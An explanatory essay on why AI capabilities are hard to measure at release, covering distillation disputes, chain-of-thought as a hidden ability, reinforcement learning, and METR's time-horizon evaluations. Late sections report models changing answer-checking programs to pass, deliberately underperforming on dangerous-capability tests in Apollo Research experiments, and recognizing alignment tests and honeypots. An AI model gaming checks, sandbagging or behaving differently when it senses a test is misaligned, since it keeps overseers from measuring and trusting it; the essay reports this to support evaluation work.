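ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reportedly decided against distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. According to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*, founder Zhang Yiming told staff that the company should sacrifice some short-term gains and avoid using others' output to climb the rankings. He argued that distillation interferes with genuine long-term breakthroughs. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) dates the ban to 2023.

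The World Journal reports that some ByteDance employees see the ban as one reason the company's language models have fallen behind those of other Chinese laboratories, and that staff have argued for years about whether to drop it. Such a lag would be expected if distillation shortens catch-up time. But the evidence comes from unnamed employees, and ByteDance differs from its rivals in other ways, such as keeping nearly all its models closed while most of the others release theirs.

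Zhang's motives are also in dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, the technology publication The Information attributed the ban to fear that Washington would retaliate against TikTok. If the ban dates from 2023, it came before American officials threatened sanctions over distillation in 2026, so those threats can't have been the original reason. ByteDance has not yet shown that refusing to copy leads to better models in the long run.

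The companies accused of copying have also produced techniques that others use, such as DeepSeek's GRPO and Moonshot's version of Muon. For K3, Moonshot described a form of attention in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialized blocks of parameters, for each token. Moonshot says that these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

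That figure is Moonshot's own, but the designs can't have come from Claude's answers, which don't show how Claude computes them. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights but accepted that distillation could not explain the model's performance. According to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, Huang said that Moonshot's core techniques and papers are public, so other groups can test them.

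The argument that copiers cannot overtake the leader therefore applies only to a company that does nothing but copy. Moonshot and DeepSeek do original research, and if the allegations are true, copying would free some of their compute for more of it. They would still lack the leader's unpublished research and best private tools. So far, no open-weight developer has taken a lasting lead on general measures of capability.

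A laboratory that sells access to its best model can make distillation slower and more expensive, but probably can't prevent it, because customers have to see the answers. Keeping the model from the public is more effective. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not generally available. The restricted access also keeps most independent researchers from testing those models.

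## Why a new model's abilities are not known at release

Outside researchers would need a long time to find out what a new model can do, even with full access to it, and its developer has much the same problem. The developer sees the model's average prediction error fall during pre-training and its average reward rise during reinforcement learning, but these averages don't show which abilities the model has learned.

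### What the training numbers leave out

The prediction error for each token is the same −ln q penalty as in distillation. Developers average it over billions of tokens, so a new skill can barely change the average. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The error on each of them falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.000045, which nobody would notice if the average was about 2.

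Developers can predict the average error fairly well. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited evidence that this error falls smoothly as models grow, and that a lower error goes with better results on many tasks. A company can use this trend to decide whether a larger model is worth the money, but not to work out which tasks the model will manage. A reward is more specific, because it is a score on tasks the developer chose. If a model passes 80% of its training problems in programming, the developer knows how well it does on those problems but very little about how it will do on other tasks.

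Developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, and a test can miss abilities the model has. A failure shows only that one way of asking didn't work. The writer Gwern makes this point in *NN Inner Monologue*, saying that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's performance. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test when they gave it only an instruction, and 71.2% when they first showed it solved examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which the researchers wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried hard but couldn't write a prompt that worked, then a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.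 Without that prompt, they might reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

For models that work as agents, testers also have to choose a scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions, runs its tools and returns the results to it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores depend on both the model's abilities and what its scaffold lets it do, so two teams' results may differ because of their scaffolds rather than their models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found the set-up made much more difference than the model version on some agent tasks. For this reason, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

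### GPT-3 and "Let's think step by step"

The best-documented case of a hidden ability began in May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The model was poor at arithmetic problems that took several steps. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that large language models did much better on such problems with chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out before the answer, and the model wrote out its own reasoning for a new problem. In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect without any examples.

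On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Wei and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 15.6% to 46.9% and that of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4% to 40.7% with the single added sentence.

None of these scores comes from the model of May 2020. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 later, with further training on following instructions, and Wei and colleagues did not test the original GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues did, on another set of word problems called MultiArith:

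| What the prompt contained | Original GPT-3 (2020) | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 44.3% | 93.0% |

The 2020 model therefore had an ability that its first tests missed, but the ability was much weaker than the famous scores suggest. Tests on smaller versions would not have revealed it. With the added sentence, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 went from 1.5% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

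Gwern offers an explanation of why writing out the steps helps. In a calculation with several steps, one error makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-step problems, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 95%. A model like GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text it has already written, so when it answers immediately it has to do all the steps at once.

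Wei and colleagues tested other explanations with LaMDA, a Google model that scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary prompting and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. To check whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more computing time, they had it write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4%. To check whether the reasoning helped by helping the model retrieve relevant facts, they had it write the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. The model seems to have needed to write useful intermediate steps before the answer.

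Gwern suspects that GPT-3 didn't work step by step unless asked because people rarely show their working in the kind of text it was trained on, and a model trained to predict ordinary text will usually answer as ordinary text does. If so, the ability was hidden because of how the model was trained. The exact wording of the prompt also mattered. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day", which was worse than with no added sentence.

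Users found the method long before researchers measured it. Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020, when early users of GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, got the model to solve arithmetic problems by writing a conversation with a character who worked through them. A forum post from the early days of GPT-3, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes getting the model to add a list of numbers by dividing the job into small parts. Its author nearly gave up several times, and a reader who tried similar prompts got much worse results.

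In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak takes the long delay between the two papers as a sign that perhaps nobody can reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before its public release. OpenAI's tests missed chain-of-thought reasoning, which supports that view. But people noticed the ability within about two months, and the other 18 months of the delay passed before anyone published a systematic measurement of it on several models and tests. The early anecdotes gave other people something to try, but didn't show how often it would work.

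### Abilities nobody knew about, and abilities the public noticed late

Users have kept finding new abilities in models after release. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and within days people were posting examples of it using small details in a photograph to work out where it was taken. OpenAI had advertised o3's ability to reason about images, but outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI knew about this particular use.

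One ability that may have been discovered only after release is identifying a writer from a short passage. *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2026 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose title states that AI needs only 150 words to identify her. Piper has published a great deal, so a model could have learned her style from its training text. Her experience is therefore weak evidence about people who have published little, and it doesn't show whether the model's developer had already tested for this ability.

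Anthropic already knew that Claude Opus 4.5 was good at programming when it released the model in November 2025, and used test scores to promote it as a programming model from the first day. Many programmers did not notice or believe how good it was until the following weeks, after they had tried it on their own projects.

What could shorten the delay depends on whether the company knows about the ability. If it does, it can publish better evidence, and users can try the model sooner. If it doesn't, even an honest report at release will leave the ability out, and only more testing can help. OpenAI seems not to have known about GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning at release, since Gwern says nobody predicted it. Most cases are probably mixed. A developer may know that its model is good at programming and still be surprised by what other people build with it.

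### Measuring hidden ability in units of compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a trivia test may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit for improvements that people make after pre-training. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. They calculate it in four steps:

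1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a developer would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained PaLM in several sizes, so the gain from chain-of-thought prompting can be compared with the gain from a larger model. On GSM8K, the version with 62 billion parameters scored 9.6% with ordinary prompting and 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. The version with 540 billion parameters scored 17.9% with ordinary prompting. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore raised the smaller model's score on GSM8K by more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute did.

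The true figure is probably well above 9, since 29.9% is far higher than 17.9%. Ordinary prompting would have needed about 65 times the smaller model's compute to reach 29.9% if the log-odds of a correct answer had kept rising with compute at the same rate as between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two points.

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Where an improvement needed extra training, it typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Chain-of-thought prompting needed no extra training, although it made answers up to ten times as long, so producing them took more compute.

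A large gain on one test is weak evidence of gains on others. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score on a test of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it didn't improve scores on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. Improvements also can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute when a model can't do a task at all on its own. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so that it could carry out chemical experiments, and no larger training run would have given a model that ability without the equipment.

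Later results suggest that the gains from simple prompting have shrunk. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains when they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with more recent models. This may be because developers now train models to reason step by step, so users get most of the benefit without asking for it.

Scaffolds can still help a great deal, at least with weaker models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that strong models wrote for a smaller one, GPT-5.4-mini. All 72 attempts raised its score, by an average of 0.275. Stronger target models made fewer errors for a scaffold to correct, and a scaffold could also spoil answers they would otherwise have got right.

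It isn't clear that this gain was hidden ability in GPT-5.4-mini. The paper describes the strong model as a "compiler of task competence", meaning that it works out how to do the task and writes instructions for the weaker model. Some of the ability therefore comes from the strong model. This matters a lot when estimating how much the original tests missed, but hardly at all when estimating what a cheap model could do for a skilled user.

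### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

A similar question is whether reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model gained in pre-training or creates new ones. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, then pre-trained models can do far more than ordinary tests detect, and anyone with the weights and enough compute could bring out those abilities later. If it creates new ones, a poor score before reinforcement learning was a more accurate measure of what the model could do.

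Researchers try to tell whether training has given a model new abilities or only made it more reliable by giving it many attempts at each problem, both before and after the training. Suppose a pre-trained model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts and the trained one on 50%. The pre-trained model still has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a 99% chance in 256. If it catches up like this across a whole test, training has made the model more reliable without enlarging the set of problems it can solve. Several studies using mathematics problems have found roughly this pattern.

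*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as what it can practically produce with a limited number of attempts and a limited amount of searching. Under this definition, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and creates one when it extends the range. The practical limit is necessary because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it can already write anything.

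They also show why elicitation can look like creation. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

where R is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has 99% and earns nothing. With β = 0.5, training raises the correct answer to about 7%. With β = 0.1, it raises it to 99.6%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would see a jump from almost constant failure to almost constant success, even though the original model could already give the answer.

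Others argue that reinforcement learning can build new skills from old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this with theory and experiments in which a model gets better at simple steps and can then complete long chains of them. Gwern uses arithmetic to show how this could work. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the chain about once in 1,000 attempts, which is too rare for most practical purposes even though the model can already do each step. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it completes the chain 60% of the time.

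Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for new abilities in a model with 7 billion parameters that could use a search tool. They trained it with GRPO on 200 questions, then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind it could answer at least once in 64 attempts:

| Type of question | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating expert solutions |
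|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do when it has to gather information in sequence. The evidence for this is thin. In the last row, the model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. And 64 failed attempts can't establish that a question was beyond the model's ability, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 64 about half the time.

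The evidence for the comparison with imitation is stronger. On the questions with dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning could answer nine that the imitating model could not, while the imitating model could answer only one that the other could not. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Both models had trained on the same 200 questions, so the difference probably comes from how they learned. Still, Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already used, which suggests that training drew out existing abilities at least as much as it suggests that training created new ones.

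*Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model before training. In its experiments with artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already produced a correct solution occasionally, because the others never earned a reward. Mastering the individual steps was not enough, but reinforcement learning brought large gains once the researchers had taught a model to combine steps well enough to succeed sometimes.

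This account seems the most useful, and it implies that testers can't tell from failures alone how close a model is to being able to do a task. A model that fails every attempt may need only a short round of training to do the task well, or it may still be far from able to do it. To find out which, testers would have to check whether the model can do the parts of the task, then try some training of their own, which takes far longer than running a benchmark.

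### Has the gap shrunk?

Researchers disagree about whether today's models still have large hidden abilities. Those who think fewer abilities are hidden now point out that developers do most of the work of drawing them out before release. Developers spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, so a user is unlikely to find a prompt that triples a leading model's score on such problems. Using much more compute per answer could still help, perhaps as much as waiting for the next model, but few people would pay for it.

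On this view, testers can also set a rough upper limit on a model's hidden abilities in other areas by assuming that, with better elicitation, it might do as well on messier work as it does on the kinds of task it was trained for. This is a sensible precaution when nothing better is available, but it assumes that skill at tasks with checkable answers is a fair guide to skill at other tasks.

Others argue that most real work takes a long time and can't be checked automatically, so developers have trained their models less thoroughly for it and put less effort into building suitable tools. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop. The model made many mistakes, and Anthropic thought better instructions and business tools would probably have prevented a lot of them. If that is right, the results of such trials depend as much on the set-up as on the model.

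In the two years after 2023, reinforcement learning added more to what models could do than people would have expected if they thought all the good ways of prompting had already been found. So the fact that nobody can name a better method today is weak evidence that none exists. Sceptics reply that many failures don't look like problems of elicitation. For example, clearer instructions often don't help when a model can't follow the logic of an unfamiliar program.

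Benchmarks usually test one model at a time, so they can also miss what models could do in combination. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks and asked how well a user would do by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Errors fell by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. When they also allowed several attempts and kept any correct answer, the reduction was 82%.

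These figures are upper limits. Reaching the first would require knowing in advance which model suits each question, and reaching the second would require a free judge that never made a mistake. With a perfect judge, lucky guesses also count as successes. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. The model that scores best in a few trials is often not the best, and Fowler and colleagues did correct for that kind of luck. Most of them work for Martian, which sells software for choosing between models and so has an interest in a large figure.

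The smallest improvement came on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out longer tasks on a computer. Choosing the best model for each task raised the score from 40.8% to 49.0%, which cut errors by 14%. This is some evidence against the idea that combining models helps most with long tasks. But a single model did each task from start to finish, so the study didn't test how well a team of agents could do by dividing the work and checking one another.

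A more direct test would take a model from one or two years ago, apply the best current methods to it, and compare the result with both its original scores and those of new models. The MultiArith results are an early example. With the best prompting of 2022, the original GPT-3 rose from 8.1% to 44.3%, so its first score was far below what it could do. But text-davinci-002 reached 93.0% with the same kind of prompt, so better prompting recovered less than half of the difference between the old model's first score and the new model's best. Further training like its successor's might have recovered some of the rest. Anyone can repeat this kind of test on old open-weight models, but closed models can be tested only while the company keeps them available.

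## How long reliable measurement takes

Measuring a new model well can take months, even when testers don't try to bring out hidden abilities. If they already have a suitable set of tasks, they can publish a score within weeks. If the model is too capable for those tasks, they have to build harder ones and measure how long people take to do them. METR has faced both situations when measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete.

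### From access to a published result

An evaluator first needs access to the model. METR can use a public model like any other customer, but it needs the company's permission to test one before release or to see internal data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still grant such access at their discretion.

METR also needs tasks that a person or a model can do without asking questions, and whose results a program can check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives two examples. One, which takes a human programmer about eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading methods on past data. The other, which takes about 30 hours, is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves quickly. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170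 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people to do it. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Ten such tasks, each attempted separately by three people, would cost at least $240,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. However many people METR hired, a 160-hour attempt would still take four working weeks.

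Running the model is much quicker, because testers can run many copies at once. Someone then has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, to avoid counting cheating as success. A model can pass an automatic check without doing the work, for instance by changing the program that checks the answer.

An apparent success can also be luck. METR had six models try to improve on the records in Jordan's speed contest for training small models, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

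Finally, METR estimates the uncertainty of the result. The calculation is quick, but the human completion times it uses are hard to measure precisely because only a few people attempt each task and some of them fail.

Extra processors can shorten the model's runs, and AI can help read transcripts, although people still have to judge the doubtful cases. Building tasks and timing people on them are much harder to speed up, but METR can do both before a model exists, so it can sometimes publish a score within weeks of a release.

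### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is the slope. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Halving the task's length raises the log-odds of success by b. The ECI is based on a curve of the same form, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the task's length.

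METR's results for two 2025 models show why the slope matters. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon, or 3.4 doublings, so its slope is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.41. GPT-5's slope is about 0.56. The curves then give these chances of success:

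| Time a person needs | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but by this calculation it is no better at ten-minute tasks, only at longer ones.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. The objection is fair against anyone who takes a five-hour horizon to mean that a model can be trusted with five hours of work. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to a 95% success rate gives a horizon of only about two minutes. That figure is very rough because it lies far from both published points, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate.

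In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's tasks because few of them involve other people or programs, scarce resources, or mistakes with serious consequences, all of which are common in real work. METR itself had listed these differences. Witkin also considers the people METR timed on the tasks a very small and biased sample.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much errors in human completion times could change models' time horizons. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the average as exact. Including people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

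The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, and ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth look slower than it is.

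### When a model outgrows the tasks

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase was real. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, there were 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR had too few tasks that the model could not do to set a firm upper limit.

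A simplified example shows how sensitive the estimate becomes. Suppose a tester relies on ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and the model's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's:

| Tasks solved out of ten | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 32 hours |
| 7 | 68 hours |
| 8 | 171 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

One more success at least doubles the estimate. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, so a single task matters less, but it can still change the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Opus 4.6's estimate, which he remembered as about 14 and a half hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

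In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concluded that it had to build much longer tasks, because most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. The new tasks were not ready when the next big jump came. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR could measure, and that METR again warned that such results were noisy.

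Marcus points out that the old tasks were still useful for measuring time horizons at an 80% or 95% success rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the range METR had covered. Reporting horizons at these higher success rates is an easy way to keep using a set of tasks for a few more months, but it cannot show how models do on work that takes people weeks.

### METR's update of November 2026

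METR published results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026, nine months after its progress report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these skills "are getting harder to measure".

Progress remained very fast on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. In April, Lee had expected week-long tasks some time in 2027, assuming a doubling time of six or seven months, which would make the horizon three to four times as long after a year.

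METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models had still improved at this task. The best were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

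Measurement is getting harder partly because longer tasks take longer to build and longer for people to complete. Open-ended tasks, such as proposing an evaluation worth running, also need expert graders because they can't be scored automatically, and experts may disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's records suggest that AI agents do much worse on real work than on tidy tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through these two figures crosses a 50% success rate at tasks of a little over two hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

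In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison for an 80% success rate. He finds horizons of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart using ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this difference comes from how people count the hours. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field well might finish up to ten times as fast. The rest probably comes from unclear instructions, connections to other work, and results that are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much.

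The results of a slow study go out of date quickly when the leading time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. By the end of an 11-week study, the horizon will be about 1.6 times as long as it was at the start.

### Weeks for a score, months for an explanation

The table compares five models' release dates with the dates of outside tests. METR published its first score for Opus 4.5 by 3 January 2026 at the latest, the date of a podcast episode that discusses the result (AXRP's *47*, 2026). Other testers may have published scores earlier than METR did, so "at the latest" marks an upper limit.

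| Model | Release | Independent score | More detailed outside study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 (METR) | August 2025 (METR's report) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 January 2026 at the latest (METR) | 29 January 2026 (METR's larger set of tasks) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | February 2026 at the latest (METR) | No clear date |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February 2026 (METR) | No clear date |
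| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 20 November 2026 at the latest (METR) | 20 November 2026 (METR's judgement tasks) |

METR published a score for Claude Opus 4.6 in the month of its release, so the wait for a score is not "months-long". The phrase better describes the wait for the more detailed studies of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, which each came about two months after the model.

Studies that try to explain a result take longer. METR's report on research at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of a July 2026 test incident, was published that October. METR's experiment with the speed contest started from a record set in March 2026, so its finding that GPT-5's gains were noise came at least seven months after the model's release.

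Testers sometimes finish before a model's release, but early tests are often short, and their results can be unreliable. METR's report on GPT-5 appeared in the same month as the model, which would have been very hard without early access. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 before release, for which METR had far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for. METR expected its results to be too low because it had little time to improve the model's scaffold and gave the agents limited computing time.

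### How thin testing leads to late warnings

Bova and colleagues mainly study how such limits affect tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They model danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. An AI system has a true level, y, and each test checks for one level. A test for a level above y never succeeds. The evaluators' estimate of y, written ŷ, is the highest level at which any test succeeded.

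The quality of testing at each level is the test sensitivity, r. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that tests have not yet revealed that a system at level y has passed level x is e^(−k(y − x)). Suppose a government wants to know as soon as a system passes level 5, and the system has already reached level 7. The chance that the tests have not yet revealed this is e^(−0.5 × 2), or 37%, if k = 0.5, and e^(−2 × 2), or about 2%, if k = 2.

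In this model, tests can miss a danger but never give a false alarm, so the average estimate is always too low. Once the system is well above zero, the average error settles at 1/k levels, which is two levels for k = 0.5 and half a level for k = 2.

The error grows quickly when evaluators have few tests for the most severe dangers. Bova and colleagues compare even testing with testing that becomes very sparse above level 6. The danger threshold is at level 5, and AI systems become more dangerous by one level in each period:

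| Test sensitivity | Chance of never noticing that systems passed level 5 | Average delay when someone does notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Close to 0 | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.27 periods |

The last row shows the worst arrangement, yet its average delay is shorter than with even testing at 0.5, only because the average leaves out crossings that nobody notices. If the threshold lies above level 6, where tests are sparse, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, however good their tests for lesser dangers are.

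If evaluators test thoroughly only for the most severe dangers, those above level 6, they badly underestimate systems that have not yet reached that level. The average delay in noticing that a system has passed level 5 grows by about one period, which leaves governments and companies less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to the current frontier and tests for dangers well beyond it.

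They also describe how competition could make the problem harder to see. Companies might pay for good tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing models early increase. The early tests would keep the estimates accurate for a while, so people may believe they understand the dangers just before new systems exceed what the tests can measure and the estimates become much less accurate.

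METR was in a similar position in early 2026, with many tasks of up to a few hours and almost none longer than 30 hours. The comparison is loose, because METR fits a curve to its results and can overestimate a model as well as underestimate it. Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly and that they could not work out the sensitivity of real tests. Their figures are useful for comparing ways of dividing a budget, but not for predicting how many months late a real warning would be.

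### Unreliable models and recognizable tests

Tests of the hardest tasks a model can do are poor at catching simple mistakes it makes occasionally. A model that answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time looks almost perfect if testers ask each question once, but someone who relies on it for 100 such answers a day will get about three wrong ones. Testers can find these errors by asking each question many times with varied wording, which is fairly quick with extra processors.

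Another problem is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. On 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes* described an experiment in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that a setting looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, a tempting chance to misbehave that testers had set up.

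Good behaviour in an alignment test is weaker evidence about real use if the model could tell what the testers were looking for, although recognizing the test does not show that the model behaves differently in it. Bova and colleagues also cite experiments by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which models deliberately did badly on capability tests for dangerous abilities. In that case, even a large set of well-timed tasks would underestimate what the model can do. Testers can make their settings more realistic, but a convincing copy of a real workplace takes longer to build than a short task with a checkable answer.

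## When copies arrive before the tests are finished

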